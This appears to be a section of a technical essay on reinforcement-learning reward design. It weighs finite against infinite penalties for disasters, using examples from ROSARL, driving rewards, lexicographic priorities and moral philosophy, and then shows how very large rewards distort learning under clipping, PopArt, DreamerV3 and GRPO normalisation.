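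### A penalty for every task

The bound above needs a discount factor and a deadline for disasters. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. It calls a policy safe if the policy minimizes the chance of ending in an unsafe state. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe for every task reward within a given range.

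Their formula uses two properties of the task:

- The diameter, D, is the largest number of steps that the agent can be expected to take before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
- The controllability, K, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances of finishing safely differ most. K is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

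Taken literally, this definition makes K zero whenever two policies are equally safe, such as two safe routes to the same goal. It makes sense only for pairs of policies that differ in safety. With that restriction, K is 1 in a task without chance and approaches 0 as chance determines more of the outcome.

The formula sets the penalty at

(R_max − R_min) × D / K,

or at −R_min if that is larger, where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. This is the weight B/δ again. As long as the range of rewards includes 0, no two policies can differ in task return by more than (R_max − R_min) × D, and K is the smallest difference in safety.

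A small example called the chain-walk illustrates the formula. From the start state, one action leads to an unsafe state and the other through a middle state to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1. If actions always work, the safe route gives a total reward of −2, so the agent takes the unsafe exit unless its penalty is greater than 2. The formula gives the same value, since D = 2, K = 1 and the rewards run from −1 to 0. If each action has the opposite effect with probability p, K falls to 1 − 2p for p below one half. At p = 0.4, K is 0.2, and this change alone makes the required penalty five times as large.

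The 2023 paper claims to prove that this value is exact, meaning that for every task reward, any larger penalty makes the best policy safe and any smaller one makes it unsafe. The claim about smaller penalties is wrong. Suppose a task has one step, in which the agent chooses between a goal with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit, and the designer allows task rewards from −1 to 1. With D = 1 and K = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 2, but the agent already chooses the goal with a penalty of 1, or with none. A weaker claim, that each smaller penalty is unsafe for at least one allowed task reward, is also wrong. The goal's reward is never below −1, so a penalty of 1.5 always works in this task.

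The error does not affect the claim about larger penalties, which is the one designers need. In a revised version of *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claim only that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds that depend on D and K. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly for every large task. A designer who wants to be safe therefore has to use a value that may be much too large.

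As a shortcut, their learning agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe state. This difference estimates the spread in task returns but leaves out K. In a noisy task, accidents lower the estimates for nearby states, which increases the penalty for the next accident. The latest version of the work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), centres on the same rule and emphasises that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

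In their 2023 experiments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared this rule with fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid. The agent starts beside a square of lava, receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and moves at random a quarter of the time. With small penalties, the agent learned to end the task early by entering the lava. With large ones, it took longer to settle on a policy. The penalty the agent estimated for itself was a good compromise. When the researchers made the agent's movements more random, its estimated penalty rose, but it also fell into the lava more often, because no policy can fully avoid lava next to the starting square.

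Another experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazard. A collision ended the run and gave the standard agent a reward of −1. That agent and two well-known methods for limiting risk earned high returns but collided often. The agent with the estimated penalty had far fewer collisions and lower returns. Its lower returns don't count against it, because the task rewarded movement towards the goal and a detour earned less. The comparison shows that a penalty of 1 was too small, but it doesn't show that the estimated penalty was close to the smallest one that works.

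Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to disasters that end the task. They also acknowledge that it treats all disasters as equally bad, so a robot trained this way would try as hard to avoid breaking a vase as to avoid hitting a baby.

### The red and blue buttons

None of these results covers the task that Alexander uses to reject large finite rewards. An agent has two buttons, red and blue. Pressing red always gives a reward of 1. Pressing blue gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no reward on other presses. An agent that puts infinite rewards first should keep pressing blue forever. Alexander asks what happens if the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000.

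The wait for the next payment doubles each time. After a payment on press n, the next one comes on press 2n, so the agent has to press blue n more times to get 1,000,000, an average of 1,000,000/n per press. Suppose it compares this average with the 1 per press that it would get from red. After press 524,288, the average is 1.91, so the agent continues with blue. After press 1,048,576, the average is 0.95, so the agent switches to red and never returns.

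An agent that discounts future rewards gives up much sooner. With γ = 0.99, pressing red forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a payment of 1,000,000 that arrives on the nth press from now is worth 1,000,000 × 0.99^(n−1).

- After press 512, the next payment is 512 presses away and worth 1,000,000 × 0.99^511, or about 5,880. The agent continues.
- After press 1,024, the next payment is 1,024 presses away and worth 1,000,000 × 0.99^1,023, or about 34. Later payments add almost nothing, so the agent switches to red.

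A reward of a billion makes the payment on press 2,048 worth about 34,000, so the agent waits for it. The next payment is worth only about 1.2, so making the reward a thousand times larger adds only one doubling.

Alexander considers a critic who lets the reward grow as well, so that press 2^j pays 1,000,000 × 2^j. This works for the agent that compares averages, because the payment doubles whenever the wait does, and the average stays at 2 million. He objects that the critic is writing the correct actions into the reward by hand, which would be hopeless in a complicated task. But even this reward is too small for an agent with γ = 0.99. After press 1,024, the next payment is 2,048 million, worth about 70,000 after discounting, so the agent waits. After press 2,048, the next payment is 4,096 million but is 2,048 presses away and worth less than 5, so the agent gives up.

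| Reward for a paid press | Comparing average pay, the agent gives up after press | With γ = 0.99, the agent gives up after press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| 1 billion | 1,073,741,824 | 2,048 |
| 1 million × the number of the press | never | 2,048 |
| Infinite | never | never |

The infinite reward works in both columns because it stays infinite when divided by n or multiplied by any power of 0.99.

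Finite rewards can work too, if they grow fast enough to cancel the discount. Suppose the payment on press 2n is 200/0.99^n. After press n, this payment is always worth about 202, which is more than the 100 from red, so the agent never gives up. Press 2,048 would then pay about 5.9 million, and press 4,096 about 174 billion. Real numbers can therefore produce the right behaviour in this task, but any fixed number fails, as does any sequence that grows too slowly. Alexander's objection to writing the answer into the reward is stronger here, because the designer now has to know the agent's discount factor as well as the timing of the payments.

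### Delay, not memory

Alexander presents the buttons as a case where the large-number argument "breaks down in non-Markov environments". If the agent sees only the two buttons, the task is not Markov, because the reward for pressing blue depends on how often the agent has pressed it. Adding the number of blue presses to the state makes the task Markov, since the next reward then depends only on the present state and action. The agents in the calculations above still give up, even though they have the exact count and reward rule.

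Jiang, Mai and colleagues use a similar fix for a different problem. Their agent has to keep its total cost within a budget, so whether its next action is acceptable depends on the cost it has already accumulated. They add this accumulated cost to the state, which lets the designer penalise only the runs that exceed the budget.

Adding the count to the state makes the buttons Markov, but it also gives the task infinitely many states, one for each count, and the sufficient-weight argument fails. After press n, the agent with γ = 0.99 can gain at most about 100 from the red button, so B is about 100. If it gives up, it loses the next infinite reward, which is multiplied by a discount of 0.99^(n−1). This multiplier serves as δ, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. B/δ is about 17,000 after press 512 and about 2.9 million after press 1,024, so a reward of a million is enough at 512 but too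 small at 1,024. Because B/δ grows without limit, no single weight exceeds it for every n.

A long delay doesn't cause this problem if it has a limit. If blue gave a reward on every thousandth press, an agent with γ = 0.99 would ignore a reward of a million but wait for one of 2.3 million. Thomas and colleagues' bound requires a single penalty of the same size for a disaster 1,000 steps away, because that penalty also has to make up for 1,000 steps of discounting. Their assumption that disaster follows within H steps rules out the growing delays on which Alexander's example depends.

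A limit on the agent's working life has the same effect. At one press per second, a machine that runs for ten years makes about 316 million presses. If it does not discount, it can collect no more than 316 million from the red button, so a reward of a billion for each paid press of the blue one produces exactly the same choices as an infinite reward. With γ = 0.99, a finite reward would also work in principle, but it would need more than 500,000 digits. Nobody could train an agent on such a number, so a finite substitute is impractical for a discounting agent with very long waits.

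Raising γ helps only up to a point. With γ = 0.999999 and a reward of a million, the agent gives up after press 1,048,576, as does the agent that compares average reward. If the task never ends and rewards are not discounted, the total reward from either button grows without limit, so the designer needs another way to compare them.

Alexander's example is a thought experiment, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a learning agent. The calculations above describe an agent that already knows the rule. A real learner would have to discover it, and the result would depend on how it learns. A learner that judged blue by its average reward over all presses would be slower to give up, because the early rewards came so close together. With a reward of a million, that average falls below 1 only after 25 million presses.

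A small test would be enough. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1,000 for each paid press, red is worth 10, while the next blue payment is worth about 38 after press 32 and about 1.3 after press 64. An agent that can see the press count and has learned the task well should therefore stop pressing blue after press 64.

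## Should any outcome be given infinite weight?

A large finite penalty is a substitute for an infinite one only if the designer wants an infinite penalty. Whether designers want one depends on how they want the agent to respond to small risks.

### What a finite penalty accepts

Suppose an action gains g on average, compared with a safe alternative, and brings disaster with probability p. If the penalty for disaster is M, the agent takes the action whenever

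g > pM.

With a penalty of M = 1,000,000, a gain of 1 justifies any risk below one in a million, and a gain of 1,000 justifies any risk below one in a thousand. The penalty therefore determines how much risk the agent will accept for a given gain. An agent that keeps accepting gains of 1 at a risk just under one in a million will cause about one disaster for every million gains. With an infinite penalty, no finite gain justifies any risk, as in the staircase example.

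If the penalty for disaster, M, is fixed at 1,000,000, the agent would accept certain disaster for any gain above 1,000,000. The designer can prevent this by making M larger than anything the agent could gain. For example, if no gain exceeds 1,000, the agent never accepts a risk of disaster above one in a thousand.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this calculation in reverse. They took reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and worked out how many crashes each one allows. They reviewed 19 papers, studied ten in detail, and could do the calculation for nine.

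For each reward, they compared the returns of three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. They presume that everyone concerned would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision. If the reward agrees, there is a crash probability p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

return(parked) = (1 − p) × return(success) + p × return(crash).

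One of the rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing road junctions, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car that doesn't move runs out of time after 20. A successful crossing then returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and staying put −1. Crossing and staying put have the same expected return when the probability of a crash, p, is 0.165, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that rate is equivalent to one collision every 110 metres.

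Another reward broke even at one collision per 1.02 km. The remaining seven give the crash a higher score than staying parked, so driving scores higher even when a crash is certain. One of them adds the car's speed in km/h to its score every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h, half of a 1 km trip adds 18,000. Hitting another vehicle subtracts 100, and a second in the wrong lane beforehand subtracts 1,000, which leaves 16,900, against 0 for staying parked. The collision penalty is ten times the one in the junction task, but driving at 60 km/h offsets it in less than a fifth of a second.

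For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives per collision. Even the stricter of the two rewards that broke even would make driving acceptable for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often. This implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km, or makes 100,000 junction crossings, per collision. Each successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than staying put, so the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require a car to be even as safe as the drunk teenager.

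These figures rest on guesses about the length and speed of the trips, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough that the guesses could be well off without changing the conclusion. The figures also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers use it in training. One of the seven rewards that rank a crash above staying parked comes from a racing game, where a crash does no real harm. Ranking a crash above staying parked is an order error, and accepting a crash every kilometre is a size error. In the junction task, a larger finite penalty would correct the error.

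### When every action carries a risk

A car that put avoiding collisions above everything else would crash less often than a drunk teenage driver, because it would never leave its parking space. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, and no benefit of the trip could outweigh that risk.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives an example in which a friend has a headache and a short drive to the pharmacy would bring relief, but the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. On a lexicographic scale with deaths in the first entry and headaches in the second, the drive has a utility of (−0.00000001, 0) and leaving the headache untreated has a utility of (0, −1). Leaving it untreated therefore ranks higher, and the driver should stay at home. The same would be true if the drive could cure a million headaches.

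The surgical robot has the same problem. It could choose operation A for its higher ordinary value because A and C carried exactly the same 1 per cent risk of death, but the risks of two real operations would almost never be exactly equal. If C's risk were 0.9999 per cent, the robot would have to choose C, and the second priority would have no effect. This may explain why, in the grid experiment by Skalse and colleagues, the agent with the strictest priorities was the safest but never collected any reward.

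Moral philosophers have discussed this difficulty at length because some moral theories include rules that no benefit can override. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used it to argue against such rules in 2006. Huemer (2010) extends the argument to every view that ranks one consideration infinitely above another in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*.

One of Huemer's examples is the rule that a court must never knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Since no court is ever completely certain of guilt, the rule needs some way of dealing with risk. Huemer considers three:

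- The court accepts no risk of punishing an innocent person. It then convicts nobody.
- The rule applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent. It then almost never applies.
- The rule applies only when the risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1 per cent.

The 1 per cent threshold leads to contradictory advice. Two convictions that each carry a 0.9 per cent risk are acceptable separately, but together they carry a risk of about 1.8 per cent, so the rule forbids the pair. Even if the court demanded far stronger evidence and kept the risk at 0.001 per cent per conviction, the total would pass 1 per cent after about 1,000 convictions.

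Huemer also considers applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. He imagines a soldier who could end a war in either of two ways, each saving many more lives than it takes. The soldier could shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or launch a missile that destroys one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and kills a million civilians. A 10 per cent threshold forbids the shot but permits the missile, because nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent.

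Huemer himself proposes giving the first consideration a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of violating it counts for p × W. This is the same rule as g > pM. It avoids the contradiction between single acts and pairs because average penalties can be added together. If two separate convictions are each worth their risk, both together are too.

Infinitely good outcomes cause the same trouble as infinitely bad ones. Huemer asks what follows if a new artistic masterpiece outweighs any improvement in the lives of people who are barely getting by. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training and money. If every chance counts, all charitable donations should go to art schools. Similarly, an agent that put Alexander's infinite rewards first would give up all its ordinary reward to search for another button like the blue one, however small its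 chance of success.

Government agencies put a finite price on risk. They use a figure called the value of a statistical life to compare the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it prevents. Knox and colleagues report that the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60 per person, and removing the 1 in 100 million risk on the drive to the pharmacy is worth about 12 cents. This practice shows that a body responsible for road safety doesn't treat death as infinitely bad when it decides about small risks, though it doesn't prove that this price, or any price, is right. The figure applies only to small risks and doesn't imply that killing a person for $11.6 million would be acceptable.

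### Keeping the second priority alive

Many people would drive to the pharmacy for a headache but would never kill someone to cure any number of headaches. Defenders of strict priorities want to keep both judgements. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. As Smith describes the proposal, the calculation leaves out outcomes whose probability falls below a small threshold.

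Smith develops a version of this. If the threshold is 1 in 50 million, the risk of death on the drive no longer counts, so the drive has a utility of (0, 0), which ranks above the headache's (0, −1). Certain death still ranks below any number of headaches.

Smith points out that the result can depend on how one divides the outcomes. Suppose the friend takes a pill from a pile of 100 million, ten of which contain poison. As a single outcome, death by poison has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is above the threshold. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the agent ignores all ten. Expected utility without a threshold doesn't have this problem, because splitting an outcome leaves the total unchanged. Smith proposes judging which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how probable. A reinforcement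 learning agent would then need a measure of abnormality, which averaging rewards does not supply.

Repetition is also a problem for an agent that acts for years. If every second a robot took a 1 in 100 million risk of killing someone, it would cause about three deaths in ten years, even though it ignored each risk as below the threshold. Applying the threshold to the total risk over ten years would make these risks count, but then almost any long period of work would exceed the threshold, as it did for the court.

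Engineers have tried similar compromises in learning agents. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds. A threshold is an absolute standard, such as "get there in 30 minutes". Once the agent meets it, further improvement on the first priority doesn't count, and the agent chooses according to the second priority. A slack is an allowed shortfall from the best possible result, such as "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route".

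Kyle Wray and colleagues introduced slack into lexicographic MDPs in 2015. Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray's group proved the method finds the right policy if the slack is small enough, but that such slacks are usually too tight to express what users want. In Skalse and colleagues' learner, for example, the total loss can be 100 times the tolerance when γ = 0.99, so a designer willing to give up at most 0.01 of the safety return can allow only 0.0001 at each decision.

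Thresholds raise a different problem for learning. Suppose a robot has 30 minutes to reach its destination and could take a scenic detour. The detour may be fine if the robot reaches the turnoff after 10 minutes, but not after 25. If the state records only the robot's position, the robot can't treat the two cases differently. Tercan and Prabhu found that the usual learning method for thresholds performs badly in many tasks for reasons like this, and may never reach the goal. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly, improving the most important objective still below its threshold while aiming to preserve the objectives ranked above it. They demonstrate it on problems where the older method failed, but claim only that it has the potential to solve the wider difficulty.

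Slack and a penalty also lead to different choices about risk when both work as intended. Suppose operation A has a 1 per cent risk of death and an ordinary value of 9.9, while operation D has a 2 per cent risk and a value of 10. With a slack of 1.5 percentage points, the robot treats the two as equally safe and picks D, which doubles the patient's risk of death for a gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 100,000 for death instead, the robot would need a gain of 1,000 to accept the same extra risk. But the robot with the slack would reject an operation with a 2.6 per cent risk whatever its benefits, because it still gives infinite weight to risk beyond the slack.

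### Three ways to choose a path

In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues compare penalties, constraints and lexicographic choice in an example where an agent has to reach a target and a region along the way is unsafe. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the length of the part inside the region.

- With a penalty, the agent minimises the length plus λ times the risk.
- With a constraint, it minimises the length while keeping the risk at or below a limit δ.
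- With lexicographic choice, it minimises the risk first and uses the length only to choose among equally safe paths.

They conclude that the lexicographic agent goes around the region, while the agent with the penalty takes a shorter path through part of it. An agent with a constraint takes either path, depending on the limit.

Their claim about the penalty depends on λ. Suppose the straight path is 10 metres long with 4 metres inside the region, a path that cuts the corner is 11 metres long with 1 metre inside, and a detour that avoids the region is 12 metres long. The agent goes straight if λ is below 1/3, cuts the corner if λ is between 1/3 and 1, and takes the detour if λ is above 1. With λ = 2, the penalty gives the same path as lexicographic choice.

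The methods differ more when no path is perfectly safe. Suppose gusts of wind sometimes push the agent into the region, so that it travels an average of 0.001 metres inside the region on the detour and 0.0009 metres on a much longer loop of 50 metres.

| Method | Path if the detour is perfectly safe | Path if every route carries some risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with λ = 0.5 | Cut the corner | Cut the corner |
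| Penalty with λ = 2 | Detour | Detour |
| Limit of 2 metres | Cut the corner | Cut the corner |
| Limit of 0 | Detour | No path meets the limit |
| Lexicographic choice | Detour | 50-metre loop |

The lexicographic agent travels an extra 38 metres to reduce its average distance inside the region by a tenth of a millimetre. A penalty would produce the same detour only if λ were above 380,000. A constraint with a limit above zero works like slack, because an agent allowed 2 metres would cut the corner even if that saved only a centimetre. A limit of zero leaves the agent with no path. Skalse and colleagues count it as an advantage of lexicographic methods over constraints that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is possible.

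Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic aims only where no trade is acceptable, and suggest they could be used to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the outside. Such a rule would be less paralysing than one about collisions if many of the system's actions carried no risk of breaking it. Huemer considers a similar defence of absolute moral rules, in which the rules apply to a person's intentions because people may know their own intentions for certain. He replies that the details of such rules still involve uncertainty. For example, someone following a rule against intentionally harming innocent people still has to decide how to treat a person who is only probably innocent. The designer of an AI system can simply block any forbidden action that software can recognise with certainty, without expressing the rule in the reward. When software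 can't recognise the action with certainty, the agent again has to weigh a probability.

### Which reward is misspecified?

A finite reward is misspecified for not being infinite only if the designer would accept no risk at all. The designer of a surgical robot can test this by asking whether any risk of death, however small, would be worth taking to cure a limp. If the designer would accept a risk of one in a million, a real number can represent the limp's utility. The finite reward is then the true reward for this choice, and an infinite penalty for death would be a size error that makes the robot refuse operations the designer wants it to perform.

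A designer who would accept no extra risk of death, whatever the benefit, has a lexicographic goal, which a finite penalty can only approximate. That designer must also accept that the robot will always choose the operation with the lowest risk of death, even if the risk is only one in a billion lower and the patient ends up unable to walk. Surgeons operate on conditions that would never kill the patient, although the anaesthetic alone carries a small risk of death. A designer who approves of such operations has a finite penalty in mind, and the difficulty is finding out how large it is.

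## What does a very large reward do to the learning process?

The calculations so far assumed that the agent finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. Real agents estimate the value of their actions from experience, usually with a neural network, and one reward far larger than the rest, such as a penalty of a million, makes those estimates less accurate.

### Disasters too rare to learn from

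Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing a penalty of 1,000,000, and otherwise brings none. The average penalty is 1, but the standard deviation is about 1,000. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) without meeting the penalty, in which case it estimates the average at 0. If it meets the penalty once, its estimate is 10. No estimate from 100,000 episodes comes close to the true average. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the agent needs about 100 million episodes, in which it meets the penalty about 100 times.

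Increasing the penalty for a disaster doesn't reduce the relative error in the agent's estimate of the average penalty. If the disaster has probability p in each episode, the standard error after n episodes is about 1/√(np) of the true average. An agent that has never experienced the disaster learns the same behaviour whether the designer set the penalty at a thousand or at infinity.

An agent that experiences the disaster early can make the opposite mistake. Many learners move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is 0.1, one disaster raises the estimated penalty by 100,000. About 110 harmless tries would bring the estimate back down to 1, but an agent that now avoids the action will rarely try it.

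*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty in testing. If one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. Showing that takes at least 100 million miles of test driving. In one of their experiments, a simulated humanoid robot trained for 300,000 episodes to stay on its feet. After training, it still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test of 100,000 episodes could easily have missed the problem.

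To solve this, they trained a second network to predict falls, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. When they started the robot in the positions this network rated most dangerous, they typically found a fall within 33 episodes. The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to the earlier versions.

Importance sampling is a related method that works during training. A simulator makes failures more frequent, and the learner gives each one correspondingly less weight. *FIRE* (2022) uses it to train an agent that decides where to keep backups in a network of servers. If servers failed at their natural rate during training, the agent might conclude that backups aren't worth the storage. In the example above, a simulator could raise the probability of disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred and reduce the penalty from 1,000,000 to 100.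 The average penalty is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to about 10, so 10,000 episodes estimate the average as precisely as 100 million did before. The designer needs a simulator that can produce the disaster and has to know how likely the disaster really is.

### Small rewards lost to rounding

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network training, adding 1 to 256 gives 256. The largest finite value in half precision, another 16-bit format, is 65,504, so a reward of 1,000,000 becomes infinity.

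In the surgery example, with a penalty of 100,000 for death, operations A and C carry the same risk and scored −990.1 and −992.08. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in this range are 4 apart, so both scores round to −992. The agent still avoids B, the most dangerous operation, but it can no longer tell A from C. The penalty takes priority over the ordinary values, as an infinite one would, but rounding has also removed the difference in ordinary values that should break the tie.

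Engineers can avoid this by adding up rewards in a wider format. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 still changes the total until it reaches about 9 quadrillion. But a wider format doesn't reduce the network's own errors. A network that predicts values to within 0.1 per cent can be wrong by 1,000 when the value is a million, which is enough to hide most differences between ordinary rewards.

### What rescaling does to the best policy

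Large rewards also disrupt training, because the training procedure adjusts the network in proportion to its prediction error. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that doubling the values a network has to predict doubles the adjustments to its last layer and quadruples those to the layers below. Adjustments that are too large can destroy what the network has already learned, so most learning systems shrink large rewards. Only some of the common methods for doing this leave the best policy unchanged.

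| Method | What a penalty of 1,000,000 turns into | Is the best policy still best? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 1 | Often not |
| PopArt | At most about 100 in the network's units | Yes, if the network is accurate enough |
| DreamerV3 | A probability on a far-off bin | Yes apart from a bonus for randomness, if the network is accurate enough |
| GRPO, one penalty in a group of eight | 2.65 | Not in general, if rewards involve chance |

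Clipping is the crudest way to handle very large rewards. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published DQN, an agent that learned to play dozens of Atari video games with the same settings. To make this possible, they limited every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but DQN received 1. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, such an agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. If a penalty of 1,000,000 for disaster were clipped to 1, an agent would accept any risk short of certainty for a gain of 1, instead of only risks below one in a million.

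Clipping nevertheless worked well on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of the games, in which collecting many rewards of any size happens to be a good strategy. A reward designer can't count on that being true in tasks where one outcome matters far more than the others.

PopArt, the method of van Hasselt and colleagues, changes the units in which the network predicts values, without changing the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values, and the network learns to predict (value − μ)/σ. Suppose the values have all been close to 0 and a value of −1,000,000 arrives. If each new value has a weight of 1/10,000 in the running averages, μ moves to about −100 and σ to about 10,000, so the network has to predict about −100 instead of −1,000,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that with this weight, no value can exceed 100 in magnitude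 in the new units.

A change of units would normally disturb every other prediction too. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and the constant b in the network's last layer:

w_new = (σ/σ_new)w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

A situation that the network valued at 5 now has the value 0.0105 in the new units, which converts back to 0.0105 × 10,000 − 100 = 5. Because every prediction converts back exactly, the best policy does not change. But a difference of 1 between two ordinary outcomes is now a difference of 0.0001, which the network may not learn to predict accurately.

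*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested PopArt on a single agent that learned 57 Atari games at once. When trained on the original scores, the agent reached 101 per cent of human performance in the median game with PopArt and stayed close to 0 without it. When trained on clipped rewards, it reached 110 per cent with PopArt and about 60 per cent without it. PopArt therefore removed most of the need for clipping on these games.

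### Logarithms and averages

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

Taking the natural logarithm of 1 plus the reward's size turns 1,000,000 into 13.8 and 1 into 0.69. An agent that maximised these compressed rewards would accept a 1 in 20 chance of losing 1,000,000 for a gain of 1. Converting the network's predictions back to the original scale doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average of logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. For a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000,000, the true average is −10,000, but the average of the compressed values is −0.138, which converts back to about −0.15.

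DreamerV3 avoids this error when it predicts rewards and returns. Its network assigns probabilities to bins at exponentially spaced values, which reach nearly 500 million in each direction. During training, a value between two bins is divided between them so that their weighted average equals the value. The prediction is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000,000 becomes a 1 per cent probability on the bins around −1,000,000, which gives the correct prediction of −10,000. But the probabilities have to be very accurate. If the network gives those bins a probability of 1 in 100,000 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000,000, it predicts −10 instead of −1.

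When DreamerV3 adjusts its policy, it divides returns by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, if that distance is above 1. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles so that a few extreme returns would not shrink all the others. The divisor barely changes if a disaster happens in one episode out of a hundred, but if it happens in one out of ten, the divisor rises to about a million and a difference of 1 between ordinary outcomes becomes 0.000001. DreamerV3 also gives the agent a small bonus for randomness, with a weight of 0.0003. In a single choice between two actions whose returns differ by 1, this bonus would then make the agent pick almost at random. Once the agent has learned to avoid the disaster, the divisor shrinks and ordinary differences affect the policy again.

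### Scores relative to a group

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's score is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

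Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns M and the rest earn 0. The mean is M/8 and the standard deviation is M√7/8, so M cancels out, and the best answer scores √7, or 2.65, while the others score −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives 2.47 for the best answer.) Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one reward in a group of G grows, its score approaches √(G − 1) and the differences between the other scores vanish. With M = 1,000,000, a reward difference of 1 among the other seven answers becomes a score difference of 0.000003. If four answers earned 1 and four earned 0, the same reward difference would become a score difference of 2.

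Within any group, a higher reward still means a higher score. The best answer therefore remains the best if each answer always earns the same reward and the model can learn each prompt separately, but this is no longer true when rewards involve chance. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Suppose a cautious answer always earns 1, while a risky one earns 1.1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −1,000,000 in the other. Training favours the risky answer because it wins 99 comparisons out of 100, even though its average reward is about −10,000.

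*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a more realistic case, in which a model may answer a question or abstain. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −9 and abstaining 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's accuracy is above 90 per cent. But if seven responses in a group of eight abstain, the remaining answer scores 2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then pushes the model towards answering whenever its accuracy is above 50 per cent. The paper's exact calculations, with penalties from 1 to 9, confirm that the size of the penalty does not affect this push.

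The division causes these changes. Subtracting the mean only multiplies the average update by a constant, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. Some engineers therefore leave the division out. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), this improved both the quality and the variety of a model's answers when the rewards came from a noisy reward model, because the division had been magnifying tiny, meaningless differences. It had little effect when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), however, leaving out the division makes questions that the model rarely gets right count for less.

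*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a failure of the same kind with small rewards. Models recommended lists of items, and the reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named a recommended item. If only one list in a group scored, and only one person had named an item on it, that vote carried as much weight as 40 votes would have. One model drifted rapidly away from its starting behaviour after about 850 training steps. Another model, trained with a control on the length of its lists, did not. The paper treats the failure as a worst case.

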